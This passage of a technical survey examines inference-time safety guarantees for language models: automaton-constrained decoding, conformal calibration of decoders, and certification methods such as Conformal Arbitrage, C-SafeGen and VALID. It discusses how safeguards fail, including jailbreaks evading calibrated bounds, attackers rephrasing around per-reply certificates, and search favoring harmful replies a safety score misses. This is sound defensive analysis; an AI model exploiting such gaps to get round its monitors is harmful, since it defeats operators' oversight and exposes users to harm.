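| 1 | `run(` | `r` → 2; `rm` → 3; `m` or `ls` → 4 |
| 2 | `run(r` | `m` → 3; `r`, `rm` or `ls` → 4; `)` → 5 |
| 3 | `run(rm` | `r`, `m`, `rm` or `ls` → 4 |
| 4 | `run(` and any other command | `r`, `m`, `rm` or `ls` → 4; `)` → 5 |
| 5 | a finished call | stop |

State 5 is the only accepting state. In state 3, the decoder blocks the closing bracket, so it can never produce `run(rm)`. It allows the letters `rm` because they could begin a longer command that the rule permits. The decoder reaches state 3 whether the model writes `rm` as one token or as `r` followed by `m`, whereas a filter that banned only the token `rm` would miss the two-token version.

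### Why the result holds for every prompt

The mask depends on the automaton and the text so far, but not on the prompt or the model's probabilities. If the starting state can reach an accepting state, at least one token is permitted at the first step. Each permitted token leaves at least one valid ending, so there is a permitted token at the next step too. The softmax gives this token a positive probability, so the decoder can always continue. (It must apply the mask before top-k or top-p sampling, which could otherwise discard every permitted token.)

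Jailbreaks, bad training, and even deliberate tampering with the model can therefore change the probabilities of permitted tokens, but they can't cause a forbidden token to be output. This guarantee is much stronger than InferenceGuard's and doesn't require an optimal search, but it depends on three conditions.

The automaton has to interpret tokens correctly. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) notes that a model's tokens rarely line up with the words of a grammar. For example, a model might write the operator `bvand` as several tokens, so the checker has to follow partial words. Overlooking a spelling breaks the guarantee, while blocking valid spellings only makes the output worse. *Guiding LLMs The Right Way* (2024) found that poor alignment between tokens and grammar can significantly reduce accuracy.

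The checker also has to be correct. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) reports that other tools for enforcing grammars often crash or produce incorrect outputs. Even a bug-free checker has to parse the text the same way as the software that will act on it. An ordinary Unix shell treats `r\m` as `rm`, so a realistic version of the automaton above would have to cover that spelling too.

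Finally, the output has to finish within the length limit. Dang, Song and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* that ordinary masking checks only whether a valid ending exists at some length. A model could keep opening brackets until it runs out of tokens, and masking would permit every step. If the limit in the example is four tokens, not counting the stop token, one token is left after `run(`, `r` and `m`. The closing bracket is blocked at that point, so the model can't finish the call within the limit.

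Dang and colleagues avoid this by working backwards from the token limit. With no tokens left, only state 5 is acceptable. With one token left, states 2 and 4 are acceptable too, because each is one step from state 5. State 3 isn't, so the decoder blocks `m` after `run(r`. The limit must still be large enough for at least one valid output.

They tested this on function calls with a limit of 128 tokens. With ordinary masking, 95.4% of outputs met the required JSON format, compared with 100% for their method. The extra check increased the time per token only from 1.83 to 1.86 milliseconds. To their knowledge, widely used systems such as XGrammar and OpenAI's API use ordinary masking and don't guarantee a valid output within a given number of tokens.

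### How masking distorts the distribution

Masking guarantees that an output is valid, but it can make some valid outputs far too likely. Suppose the model starts with token a 90% of the time and token b 10% of the time. Only 1% of its continuations after a are valid, while all of its continuations after b are. Both tokens have at least one valid ending, so masking permits both and picks a 90% of the time. Among the valid texts that the model would write without a mask, the share that start with a is only

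$$\frac{0.9\times0.01}{0.9\times0.01+0.1\times1}=\frac{0.009}{0.109}\approx8\%.$$

The correct target is the reference distribution with the invalid texts removed and the rest rescaled. *AdapTrack* (2025) puts this as a requirement that any two valid outputs keep the ratio of probabilities that the model gave them. To sample from this target one token at a time, a decoder needs the probability $c(x,y_{\le t})$ that the reference model would finish the partial reply $y_{\le t}$ validly:

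$$\pi^{*}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\,c(x,y_{\le t}).$$

This is the exact next-token rule from reward-guided decoding, with an exponentiated score of 1 for valid texts and 0 for invalid ones. Masking replaces every positive $c$ with 1.

Masking makes the smallest possible change at each step, as Miyaoka and Inoue proved for their filter, but the total change can be much larger than necessary. If a has only one valid continuation, the masked distribution has a KL divergence of 4.14 from the reference distribution, compared with 2.22 for the correct target.

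In *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) show this effect with Mixtral-8x7B. They asked the model for a binary string ending in 1, which it produced about 90% of the time without a mask. They then imposed a grammar that accepts only 00000 and the five-digit binary strings that start with 1. With masking, every output fit the grammar, but only 30% ended in 1. About half the time, the model started with 0, which left 00000 as the only valid string.

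### Correcting the distortion

Rejection sampling avoids distortion by drawing complete replies until one is valid. In the example with a and b it needs about nine draws on average, but *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) notes that the number of draws isn't guaranteed. Computing $c$ exactly isn't practical either. Park and colleagues explain that a language model's last token can depend on every earlier one, so the sum over possible endings doesn't break into smaller parts.

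Their method, ASAp, learns $c$ from its own samples. Like masking, it starts by assuming that $c=1$ wherever a valid ending exists. After each sample, it records how much probability the mask removed at each step and lowers its estimates to match. Suppose that 99% of the probability after `a` goes to tokens that the grammar blocks immediately. The first time ASAp samples `a`, it lowers its estimate of $c$ from 1 to 0.01, and afterward it picks `a` 8% of the time. If the dead ends come later in the text, ASAp needs more samples to discover them.

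Park and colleagues prove that ASAp's estimates never fall below the true values and that its samples converge to the correct distribution. Every sample is valid from the start, but the first is no less distorted than a sample drawn with masking. The estimates apply to only one prompt because they are built from the model's probabilities for that prompt. Özgü and colleagues found that running ASAp to convergence took too much computation in their tests, so they stopped it at 100 samples per grammar.

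*Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) describes masking and ASAp as two extremes of one algorithm. When the model picks an invalid token, masking goes back one token and ASAp goes back to the beginning. The paper's method goes back a random distance, most often to a recent token where the model was uncertain. It is faster than ASAp but less exact.

Ctrl-G, which Honghua Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2024, instead estimates $c$ with a simpler model, a hidden Markov model trained to imitate the language model. A hidden Markov model moves at random between a fixed set of hidden states and emits a token from each. Its future tokens depend only on its current hidden state, so an algorithm can work backwards through every pair of hidden state and automaton state to compute the exact probability of a valid ending under this model. If the hidden Markov model imitates the language model badly,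 the decoder may favor the wrong valid outputs, but the automaton still rules out the invalid ones.

Ctrl-G handles only deterministic automata, in which each token leads from a given state to exactly one next state. Dang and colleagues extend the approach to nondeterministic automata, in which a token can lead to several states and a text is valid if at least one path ends in an accepting state. Nondeterministic automata can be far smaller than deterministic ones. For the SQL database language, theirs had 31,858 states, while the computer ran out of memory while building a deterministic one. Dang and colleagues also add sequential Monte Carlo to correct for the hidden Markov model's errors.

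With 16 partial replies running at once, their method chose the right function call 71.6% of the time, compared with 69.7% for ordinary masking. It took about ten times as long per token as unconstrained generation. With a much smaller hidden Markov model, it took about three times as long as unconstrained generation and still reached 71.5%. On SQL with eight partial replies, the full method scored 69.1% and masking with the length check alone scored 69.0%, so the hidden Markov model added almost nothing there.

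SHIM, from Özgü and colleagues, requires even less computation. It trains a small model to predict $c$ from the parser's state and the candidate token, both of which the masking software already has. SHIM uses the prediction only to rescale the probabilities of permitted tokens, so every output remains valid. Its KL divergence from the correct distribution was up to 113 times lower than that of masking, with negligible extra time. The divergence was measured only on the valid texts found in 1,000 samples from the language model.

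### Checking what a program does

Grammars can enforce the form of a computer program, but a well-formed program can still divide by zero. In *AGDECODE*, Maghera, Arya and colleagues (2026) extended constrained decoding to rules about what a program does when it runs. They tested the method on the programming language C, with rules against dividing by zero, using variables that have no value, and accessing memory through a null pointer, which points nowhere.

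AGDecode represents an unfinished program as a tree with holes for the missing parts. It translates the tree and the rules into logical constraints, then uses a solver, a tool that searches for proofs, to check whether any way of filling the holes satisfies them. For example, if the model writes `16 / num` without first establishing that `num` can't be zero, nothing it writes later can repair the error, so the decoder has to block the division.

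Maghera and colleagues prove that AGDecode is sound and complete if its solver always gives a correct answer. Their soundness and completeness theorems for generation both show that AGDecode never blocks text that could still become a valid program. The safety guarantee comes from a separate result, that the solver accepts a finished program exactly when it obeys the rules.

Real solvers sometimes run out of time. In conservative mode, AGDecode then rejects the token, which preserves safety but may leave no allowed continuation. In speculative mode, it accepts the token and relies on a later check of the whole text. Maghera and colleagues ran their tests in speculative mode, using CodeLlama-13B on 77 programming tasks. Between 21.7% and 25.4% of the checks reached the five-second limit. An operator could still get the full guarantee in this mode by releasing only programs that pass a final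 check.

The paper's evidence that the rules work is an example, not a success rate over all the tasks. In the example, the model wrote `assert(arr)`, which checks that a pointer isn't null, and later used that pointer to read memory. When the researchers removed the check, AGDecode blocked the read.

The tests also showed a problem like the one in the binary-string example. When the model wrote `*` to read from an unchecked pointer, AGDecode allowed it because a safe pointer could have followed. AGDecode then blocked the unchecked pointer, and the attempt almost always failed.

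The guarantee covers only rules that someone has written down. Maghera and colleagues warn that writing these by hand is error-prone. Their version covers a subset of C and doesn't model memory, so it can't guarantee memory safety in general.

### Automata for diffusion language models

Masking one token at a time assumes that a model writes from left to right. A diffusion language model instead starts with a row of blanks. At each step, it predicts every position separately, draws a complete text, keeps some of the tokens and blanks out the rest. Checking each position separately isn't enough to guarantee a valid output. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (Dang and Ermon, 2026) gives the example of a format that accepts both "1." and ".1". A full stop is allowed in either position, but a model that picks it in both writes "..",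 which is invalid.

At each step, Dang and Ermon sample the whole text at once from the model's predictions, restricted to texts that the automaton accepts. The predictions for different positions are independent within a step, so an algorithm can compute the restricted distribution exactly, without using a hidden Markov model in place of the language model. The method keeps only tokens from a valid text, so the next step always has at least one valid way to fill the remaining blanks.

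The sampling is exact only within each step. Dang and Ermon acknowledge that sampling exactly from the model's overall distribution, restricted to valid texts, is intractable. With a nondeterministic automaton, every output is still valid, but even a single step is approximate because a text counts once for each path that accepts it.

The table gives their results for the diffusion model Dream-7B when it always took the most probable choice.

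| Task | What the automaton enforces | Accuracy without it | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function calls | the function's format | 63.9% | 71.5% |
| 4×4 Sudoku | the grid's format and the given numbers | 36.4% | 92.4% |
| Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle | correct sums that reach the target | 53.6% | 100% |
| SQL | the grammar and the names of tables and columns | 52.7% | 53.0% |
| School mathematics | where symbolic expressions may appear | 39.9% | 40.2% |

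With random sampling, accuracy on function calls rose from 22.3% to 69.0%, mainly because without the automaton Dream often broke the format. In a separate timing test, the method increased running time by 4%.

All the constrained outputs obeyed their automata, but the automaton's rules were enough to make an answer correct only in Countdown. Encoding Sudoku's rules for rows, columns and boxes would have required an exponentially larger automaton, so Dang and Ermon left them out, and 7.6% of the grids were wrong. Every function call had a valid format, but more than a quarter were wrong.

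### What a program can't check

A valid tool call can still do damage. A grammar that permits only read-only database queries can prevent the model from deleting records, but a query that reads every customer's home address is as valid as one that counts customers. An operator can block that query by leaving the address column out of the grammar, but only if they anticipate the danger. Dang and Ermon warn that their method could help someone generate "syntactically valid but malicious tool calls or database queries".

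In principle, an automaton could block every harmful reply, because a maximum length makes the number of possible replies finite and an automaton can recognise any finite set of texts. The difficulty is deciding which replies to block. Whether a reply is harmful can depend on who is asking and what they intend to do, and whether it is misleading depends on facts outside the text. For example, the statement that a shop is open on Sundays is misleading only if the shop is closed then. Several theorems concern whether any fixed set of rules could capture such judgements.

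A learned classifier can make these judgements, but using one as the checker leads to the same problems as in CBF-LLM. In particular, there is no practical way to find out whether a neural network would accept at least one possible ending.

Enforcing a format can increase harm. Suppose the operator of the four-reply model requires a format that the safe answer B and the harmful answers C and D satisfy, but the refusal A doesn't. Even if the decoder samples from the correct conditional distribution, the share of harmful replies rises from 20% to 40% because the model can no longer refuse. Allowing the refusal as a valid output brings the share back to 20%.

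## Can testing on sample prompts certify a decoder?

No program can decide exactly whether a reply is harmful, but an operator can count how often a decoder fails on sample prompts and use that count to calculate an upper limit on its failure rate. The calculation doesn't depend on how the decoder works, so it applies even to a program like InferenceGuard, whose own theorem doesn't cover it. However, the limit holds only for prompts from the same source as the sample. Domain certification covers every prompt, but it limits the probability of only one given reply at a time.

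### Counting failures

Suppose an operator draws $n$ independent prompts from a distribution $\mathcal D$, generates one reply to each and finds $k$ failures. The upper limit on the failure rate, at confidence $1-\delta$, is the highest rate that would still produce so few failures with probability at least $\delta$:

$$\hat p=\max\{p:\;\mathbb P(\mathrm{Bin}(n,p)\le k)\ge\delta\},$$

where $\mathrm{Bin}(n,p)$ is the number of failures in $n$ independent trials that each fail with probability $p$. With no failures, this becomes $\hat p=1-\delta^{1/n}$.

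If a decoder produces no failures on 1,000 prompts, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 0.3%. A decoder that fails at that rate would pass the test one time in twenty and would produce about 3,000 failing replies in a million. Lowering the limit to one in a million would require about three million independent prompts without a failure. Five failures in 1,000 prompts would raise the limit to about 1.05%.

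The prompts have to be independent, so 1,000 replies to the same ten prompts are much weaker evidence than replies to 1,000 independent prompts. The operator also has to choose the decoder before the test. If 20 versions of a decoder all fail 0.3% of the time and the operator tests each on its own 1,000 prompts, there is a 64% chance that at least one version passes without a failure.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, deal with this by treating each setting $\lambda_j$ of a system as a hypothesis to reject, namely that its risk $R(\lambda_j)$ exceeds the limit $\alpha$. Risk here means the expected loss, and a loss can be any number from 0 to 1. If $\hat R_j$ is the average loss on the calibration set, the evidence against the hypothesis is the p-value

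$$p_j=\min\left(e^{-n\,h(\min(\hat R_j,\alpha),\,\alpha)},\;\;e\cdot\mathbb P\big(\mathrm{Bin}(n,\alpha)\le\lceil n\hat R_j\rceil\big)\right),$$

with $h(a,b)=a\log\frac ab+(1-a)\log\frac{1-a}{1-b}$. A small p-value means that such a low average would be unlikely if the risk were above $\alpha$. With $N$ settings, the Bonferroni correction accepts only those with $p_j\le\delta/N$. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the calibration data, every accepted setting then has a risk of at most $\alpha$. For 20 settings and no failures on 1,000 prompts, the correction doubles the 95% limit from 0.3% to 0.6%. The operator can avoid the correction by fixing an order in advance, such as from most to least cautious, and stopping at the first setting that fails the test.

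### Conformal risk control

If a system has a single dial that only ever makes it safer, there is a simpler way to set it. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, let $L_i(\lambda)$ be the loss on prompt $i$ when the dial is at $\lambda$. The loss never exceeds $B$ and never rises as $\lambda$ rises, and at the highest setting it is at most $\alpha$. Their rule picks the smallest $\lambda$ that satisfies

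$$\frac{1}{n+1}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n}L_i(\lambda)+B\right)\le\alpha.$$

In effect, the rule treats the next prompt as having the largest possible loss. With 999 calibration prompts, a limit of 5% and a loss of 1 for each failure, the rule picks the least cautious setting with at most 49 failures.

The proof assumes that the calibration prompts and the next prompt are exchangeable, which means that every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. Suppose we knew all $n+1$ losses and set the dial to the smallest $\lambda'$ at which their average is at most $\alpha$. The next prompt is equally likely to be any of the $n+1$, so its expected loss at $\lambda'$ is at most $\alpha$. The real rule chooses a setting at least as high as $\lambda'$, because it assumes the unknown loss takes its maximum value. Since raising the setting never raises the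 loss, the expected loss at the real setting is also at most $\alpha$.

As *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) points out, this expectation is over both the calibration data and the next prompt. It does not cap the risk of the particular decoder an operator ends up with. In the example with 999 prompts, if the dial can move continuously, just under half of all calibration sets lead to a true failure rate above 5%, and about 8% lead to one above 6%. *Learn then Test* limits the chance of a calibration set that leads to a failure rate above the target, but it requires a more cautious setting.

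Angelopoulos and colleagues show that without the requirement that the loss never rise, the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to $B$, whatever the limit. Replacing each loss with the worst loss at that setting or any more cautious one restores the guarantee, but this can be very conservative. Steering a decoder changes which replies it writes, and *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) notes that expected loss need not fall steadily when the setting controls a distribution over actions. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) shows that a loss that never rises makes the calibration rule stable, and that stability is enough to control the risk. Other stable rules can therefore have guarantees even when the loss sometimes rises.

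Best-of-N meets the requirement because, for a fixed set of candidates, raising the multiplier $\lambda$ in $r-\lambda c$ never selects a reply with a higher cost. An operator could therefore use conformal risk control to set LARA's multiplier for best-of-N, as long as the candidates always include a refusal with zero cost and the multiplier can be set high enough to select it.

### Conformal Arbitrage

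*Conformal Arbitrage* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) uses this method to decide when one model can act alone and when a more cautious one should take over. The Primary model scores every option on the main goal, such as helpfulness. The Guardian, which can be another model or a person, scores options on safety or accuracy. With the dial at $\lambda$, the system works as follows.

1. Keep every option whose Primary score is within $\lambda$ of the highest.
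2. If only one option is left, return it.
3. Otherwise, return the remaining option that the Guardian scores highest.

Suppose the options are the four replies from the running example. The Primary scores A at 0, B at 0.5, and C and D at 1, while the Guardian scores safe replies at 1 and harmful ones at 0. At $\lambda=0$, only C and D remain, so the Guardian has to pick a harmful reply. At $\lambda=0.5$, B is also available and the Guardian picks it.

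The loss is the gap between the Guardian's highest score for any option and its highest score among the options that remain. Raising $\lambda$ only adds options, so the loss never rises. Conformal risk control therefore applies, and it guarantees that the expected loss on a new prompt is at most $\alpha$.

This guarantee limits the average loss, and the loss measures only how much worse the chosen reply is than the option the Guardian scores highest. If all the options are harmful and the Guardian scores them equally, the loss is zero, although the abstract describes the guarantee as a limit on the long-run frequency of undesirable events such as safety violations. Because the limit is on an average, with $\alpha=0.1$ and scores of 0 and 1 the system can return a harmful reply on one prompt in ten, even if a safe reply was available each time.

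The method needs a finite list of options to score, and Overman and Bayati tested it only on multiple-choice tasks. They expect free text to require specially designed loss functions. One could sample 16 replies to each prompt and treat them as the options. The prompts with their samples would still be exchangeable, but the guarantee would compare the chosen reply only with the best of those 16, which might all be harmful.

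For the safety test, Overman and Bayati took 3,552 prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, each with two existing replies of different severity, where annotators hadn't marked the more helpful reply as the safer one. GPT-4.1, as the Primary, scored helpfulness. The Guardian picked the reply that human annotators had labelled less severe. Each of 30 trials used 500 prompts for calibration and 500 for evaluation. Excess severity is the number of levels, from 0 to 3, by which the chosen reply was more severe than the safer one.

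| System | Chose the more helpful reply | Average excess severity | Guardian decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary alone | 51.9% | 0.676 | 0% |
| Limit 0.50 | 44.3% | 0.482 | 35.6% |
| Limit 0.30 | 32.5% | 0.245 | 71.7% |
| Limit 0.10 | 21.4% | 0.080 | 91.8% |
| Guardian alone | 15.6% | 0 | 100% |

Every average was below its limit. At the same severity, the system chose the more helpful reply 1 to 4 percentage points more often than random switching between the two models. This modest gain relies on a Guardian that reads human labels, which don't exist for newly written replies. The set-up is also inconsistent, because with Guardian scores of 0 and 1 the paper's formula gives a loss of 0 or 1, while severity goes up to 3. If the calibration did use severity, the rule should have counted the unknown prompt as 3 instead of 1. With 500 prompts, this changes the average by only 0.004.

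One test measured cost and accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, with the small model GPT-4.1 nano as the Primary and GPT-4.1 as the Guardian. The Guardian alone answered 83.3% of questions correctly and cost \$0.62 per 1,000 questions. With a permitted drop of ten percentage points, the combined system answered 76.6% correctly and cost \$0.41 per 1,000. With a permitted drop of 25 points, it did slightly worse than random switching at the same cost.

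Overman and Bayati also state a theorem that the calibrated threshold has an expected shortfall on the main goal proportional to $1/n$, compared with the best threshold that meets the limit. The proof wrongly applies a bound on the average over calibration sets to each set separately. A threshold from $n$ samples typically misses its target by about $1/\sqrt n$, and the theorem's assumptions allow the shortfall to be that large too. The guarantee on the loss doesn't depend on the faulty step.

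### C-SafeGen

*C-SafeGen*, by Kang, Chen and Li, combines a decoder for free text with a certificate based on calibration prompts. The decoder writes one claim (roughly a sentence) at a time, and a guardrail model checks the text after each claim. If the guardrail's probability for "safe" doesn't exceed its highest probability for an unsafe category by a set margin, the decoder deletes the latest claim and writes another. After too many failed attempts, it adds noise to the language model's stored internal state to get more varied continuations.

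The risk of a reply is $R_G(x,y)=1-G(\text{safe}\mid x,y)$, where $G$ is the guardrail's probability that the reply is safe. Theorem 1 appears in the paper as

$$\mathbb P\left[R_G(x,P_\alpha(x))\le\hat r_\alpha\right]\ge1-\delta,$$

where $P_\alpha(x)$ is the reply that the decoder gives with configuration $\alpha$. Read literally, this means that a single reply has a risk of at most $\hat r_\alpha$ with probability $1-\delta$.

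The proof doesn't establish this. It calculates $\hat r_\alpha$ by inverting the two parts of the p-value from *Learn then Test*, and both parts are inequalities about an average. The proof even begins by assuming that the bound exceeds $\mathbb E[R_G]$. What follows from it is

$$\mathbb P_{S}\left[\,\mathbb E_{x\sim\mathcal D}\big[R_G(x,P_\alpha(x))\big]\le\hat r_\alpha\right]\ge1-\delta,$$

where $S$ is the calibration set and the expectation also covers the decoder's random choices.

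A counterexample shows that the printed version is false. Suppose 10% of a decoder's replies have a risk of 1 and the rest have a risk of 0, and that exactly 100 of 1,000 calibration replies are risky. With $\delta=0.05$, the formula gives $\hat r_\alpha\approx0.122$. The average risk is 0.10, which is below this bound, so the correct version holds here. But only 90% of individual replies are below the bound, not the 95% stated in the printed theorem. The correct version still gives a loose limit on individual replies, because by Markov's inequality, if the average risk is at most 0.122, no more than 24.4% of replies can have a risk of 0.5 or higher.

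The procedure in Theorem 2 tests several configurations at once and certifies those whose risk is below a chosen level $r$, again with probability at least $1-\delta$. The theorem's wording has the same problem, so it too limits the average risk of each certified configuration. Kang and colleagues treat the tests as independent in the proof, although they can share calibration prompts. The guarantee still holds because the Bonferroni correction also works for dependent tests. If no configuration is safe enough, the certified set can be empty.

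Theorem 3 is about the decoder itself. It assumes that if the guardrail rejects the text up to the end of some claim, it also rejects every complete reply that begins with that text. This assumption can easily fail. A reply might start with "Some people mix bleach and ammonia to clean faster" and go on to explain that the mixture releases toxic gas. A guardrail could reject the opening but approve the full reply, and the decoder would then discard a useful warning. Theorems 1 and 2 don't need this assumption.

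Under it, Kang and colleagues say that without the added noise, the decoder samples exactly from the language model's distribution restricted to the replies that the guardrail approves. This is false for the same reason that masking distorts constrained decoding. In the earlier example with openings a and b, suppose each opening is a complete claim that the guardrail approves. C-SafeGen keeps a and rewrites the next claim until one passes, so 90% of its replies start with a, compared with about 8% in the restricted distribution.

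The mistake is in a sum over failed attempts. Let $u$ be the probability that the guardrail rejects the next claim, and let $v$ be the probability that the model writes a particular approved claim. The chance that the decoder eventually keeps that claim is

$$v+uv+u^2v+\cdots=\frac{v}{1-u}.$$

The proof multiplies every term by an extra factor of $1-u$, which makes the total $v$ and hides the distortion. The corrected total depends on $u$, which varies between partial replies. The error affects which approved replies the decoder favours, but it doesn't affect whether the guardrail approves a reply.

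Kang and colleagues ran their experiments on harmful requests from the benchmarks AdvBench and JailbreakBench, adding suffixes that an attack had optimised against the unprotected Llama models. Observed average risk stayed below the bound in every setting, and C-SafeGen had the lowest risk of all the methods tested. They describe the gap between bound and observed risk as minimal, but they show it only in a plot and don't state the number of calibration samples or $\delta$, both of which strongly affect the gap. For an observed average of 0.05 and $\delta=0.05$, the formula gives a bound of about 0.117 with 100 samples and 0.067 with 1,000.

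With the risk level set at 0.10, all the certified configurations had an observed risk below it, and a stricter margin for the guardrail lowered the risk further. The decoder took about 7 seconds per reply, or under 5 if it stored its earlier calculations, compared with more than 40 for best-of-10. C-SafeGen's claim to be the first framework for certifying safety risks in language-model output is debatable, since *C-RAG* (2024) had already calculated the same kind of bound on generation risk for models that look up documents before answering.

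### A bound that covers every prompt

A developer of a medical chatbot may want assurance that no prompt, however cleverly written, will make it help with tax fraud. *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) provides a bound for this purpose. Its method, VALID, pairs a general language model $L$ with a small guide model $G$. This $G$, which is not C-SafeGen's guardrail, is trained only on text from the permitted domain and does not receive the prompt as input.

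VALID draws a reply $y$ of $N_y$ tokens from $L$ and accepts it only if

$$\log_2\frac{L(y\mid x)}{G(y)}\le kN_y.$$

Otherwise it draws again, up to $T$ times, and then abstains. Whatever the prompt, the resulting system $M$ satisfies

$$M(y\mid x)\le2^{kN_y}\,T\,G(y).$$

In each round, VALID draws $y$ with probability $L(y\mid x)$ and accepts it only if that probability is at most $2^{kN_y}G(y)$. There are at most $T$ rounds, so the probability that VALID outputs $y$ is at most $T\,2^{kN_y}G(y)$. This bound doesn't depend on the prompt, so an attacker can't change it by rewording a request.

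Suppose replies are ten tokens long, with $k=1$ and $T=1$. The language model $L$ gives each token a probability of 0.1. The guide gives each token 0.05 in a medical reply and 0.01 in an off-topic reply. The ratio per token is 2 for the medical reply, which VALID just accepts, and 10 for the off-topic reply, which it rejects. With another prompt, the off-topic reply might be less likely under $L$ and VALID might accept it, but the bound limits the probability that VALID outputs it to about $10^{-17}$ for any prompt.

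That limit applies to one exact string of tokens. An attacker would accept any of the many phrasings of the same advice, and the probability of getting one of them can be as high as the sum of their separate bounds. If a forbidden answer has $10^{12}$ phrasings with a bound of $10^{-10}$ each, the sum is 100, which is useless as a bound because a probability can't exceed 1. Emde and colleagues call the sum over all forbidden replies intractable, so their domain certificate uses the largest single bound instead. They also can't list every forbidden reply, so they calculate that largest bound from a sample.

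This affects their advice to operators. For a system that handles ten requests per second, or about 315 million per year, they suggest a certificate of about $10^{-9}$ to limit replies from a forbidden set to one per year. That works if the set contains only one reply, but for a set of 1,000, the certificate would allow up to 315 forbidden replies per year.

The medical experiment used Llama-3-8B as the language model and a 184-million-parameter guide trained on questions about biomedical research. The off-topic replies came from general-knowledge questions. With $k$ set so that VALID rejected 10% of the medical replies, at least 95% of the off-topic replies had a bound below $10^{-10}$. The next table shows how much a stricter certificate lowers the score on PubMedQA, a benchmark of biomedical questions. An answer counts only if the language model gets the question right and VALID accepts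 the correct response.

| Largest bound on any sampled off-topic reply | PubMedQA score |
|---|---|
| No certificate | 73.4% |
| $10^{-5}$ | 66.7% |
| $10^{-10}$ | 47.7% |

At $10^{-5}$, VALID rejected about 15% of medical replies. More attempts per prompt would reduce refusals but raise the bound in proportion.

The guide checks whether a reply is on topic, not whether it is harmful. It may not be able to tell correct medical advice from a similar sentence with the opposite meaning, and Emde and colleagues acknowledge that VALID probably can't align a model. Because the guide doesn't use the prompt, it can also accept a reply that makes sense only for a different question. In their example, a tax chatbot could answer "Once a year" when someone asks how often to shower.

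### What happens when the prompts change

A binomial limit fails when the prompts in service differ enough from the sample. Suppose a decoder fails on 0.3% of ordinary prompts, and 1% of the prompts in service are jailbreaks that always work. The overall failure rate is then about 1.3%, more than four times as high, and it is 100% for a user who sends only jailbreaks. Attackers also choose prompts after seeing how the decoder responds, so their prompts are not exchangeable with the calibration set even if they ask about the same subjects.

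Conformal risk control can adjust for a change in the mix of prompts if the operator knows how much more or less common each kind has become. Angelopoulos and colleagues show how to weight the calibration losses to match. Suppose one kind makes up 1% of the calibration distribution and 50% of the prompts in service. Its losses then need a weight of 50, which raises the largest possible loss from 1 to 50. For a limit of 5%, the rule then needs at least 999 calibration prompts, even if none of them fails. Weighting can't help with a kind of attack that had no chance of appearing in the calibration set, because there are no losses to weight.

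For unknown changes, they add a penalty to the limit:

$$\mathbb E[L_{n+1}(\hat\lambda)]\le\alpha+B\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{TV}(Z_i,Z_{n+1}).$$

The total variation distance $\mathrm{TV}$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event, and $Z_i$ is the $i$-th data point. The sum makes this bound useless for large calibration sets. With 999 prompts and a distance of 0.01 for each, the penalty is almost 10, although the loss can't exceed 1. The bound is much better if the calibration prompts all come from one distribution, the new prompt is independent of them and losses lie between 0 and $B$. The calibrated setting is then fixed before the new prompt arrives, so changing that prompt's distribution can raise the expected loss by at most $B$ times the distance between the old and new distributions. In the same example, a 5% limit on the expected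 loss would rise to 6%.

If the Primary in Conformal Arbitrage is confidently wrong about an unfamiliar kind of prompt, only one option remains and the others never reach the Guardian. C-SafeGen's guardrail, by contrast, keeps checking every claim on unfamiliar prompts. The decoder may still work well on them, but the calibrated bound no longer applies. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that new kinds of queries and attacks may compromise safety. Their own test provides little evidence about this, because its suffixes targeted the unprotected models rather than the complete decoder.

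VALID's bound on a given reply stays the same when the prompts change, but the rate of false refusals can change. If patients describe symptoms in slang that the guide has rarely seen and the replies use the same slang, VALID will reject more replies. The domain certificate also depends on which forbidden replies the developer sampled. It may not cover a harmful reply that an attacker finds if that reply reads like ordinary medical text, because the guide then gives it a fairly high probability.

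## What is left of a guarantee when the safety score is wrong?

VALID can accept a harmful reply that reads like ordinary medical text, and any learned safety score can make a similar mistake. A theorem about the score still gives a limit on true harm, but we must add to that limit the rate at which the decoder returns harmful replies that the score misses. This rate depends on the decoder as well as the score. In the running example, searching harder for helpful replies raises it from about 6% to 99%.

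### One missed reply

Suppose the cost model gives reply D a score of 0 instead of 1. It still scores 95% of the reference model's replies correctly. A filter that blocks every reply with a positive score then blocks C and passes A, B and D. The filter satisfies a hard constraint on the score, because no reply it passes has a positive score.

The passed replies have a total reference probability of 0.85, so D makes up $0.05/0.85=5.9\%$ of the filter's output, well below the reference model's 20% rate of harmful replies. But tilting the passed replies by reward with scale 1 gives A, B and D weights of 0.500, 0.815 and 0.369. This raises D's share to $0.369/1.685=21.9\%$, slightly more than the reference model's 20%.

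With best-of-N, the decoder draws $N$ replies from the reference model, discards those the cost model flags and returns the most helpful of the rest. D has the highest reward of the three replies that can pass, so the decoder returns it whenever it is drawn at least once, which happens with probability $1-0.95^N$.

| Decoder | Harmful according to the cost model | Truly harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 15% | 20% |
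| Filter | 0% | 5.9% |
| Filter and tilt | 0% | 21.9% |
| Filter and best-of-10 | 0% | 40.1% |
| Filter and best-of-100 | 0% | 99.4% |

Search makes this mistake worse because D has a high reward and the safety score fails to flag it. If D had a reward of 0, best-of-N would almost never return it. Harmful requests tend to produce responses like D, because a complete answer is both more helpful and more harmful than a refusal.

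### From the score to harm

Every harmful reply is either flagged or missed, so for any decoder $\pi$,

$$\mathbb P_\pi[\text{harmful}]\;\le\;\mathbb P_\pi[\text{flagged}]+\mathbb P_\pi[\text{harmful and not flagged}].$$

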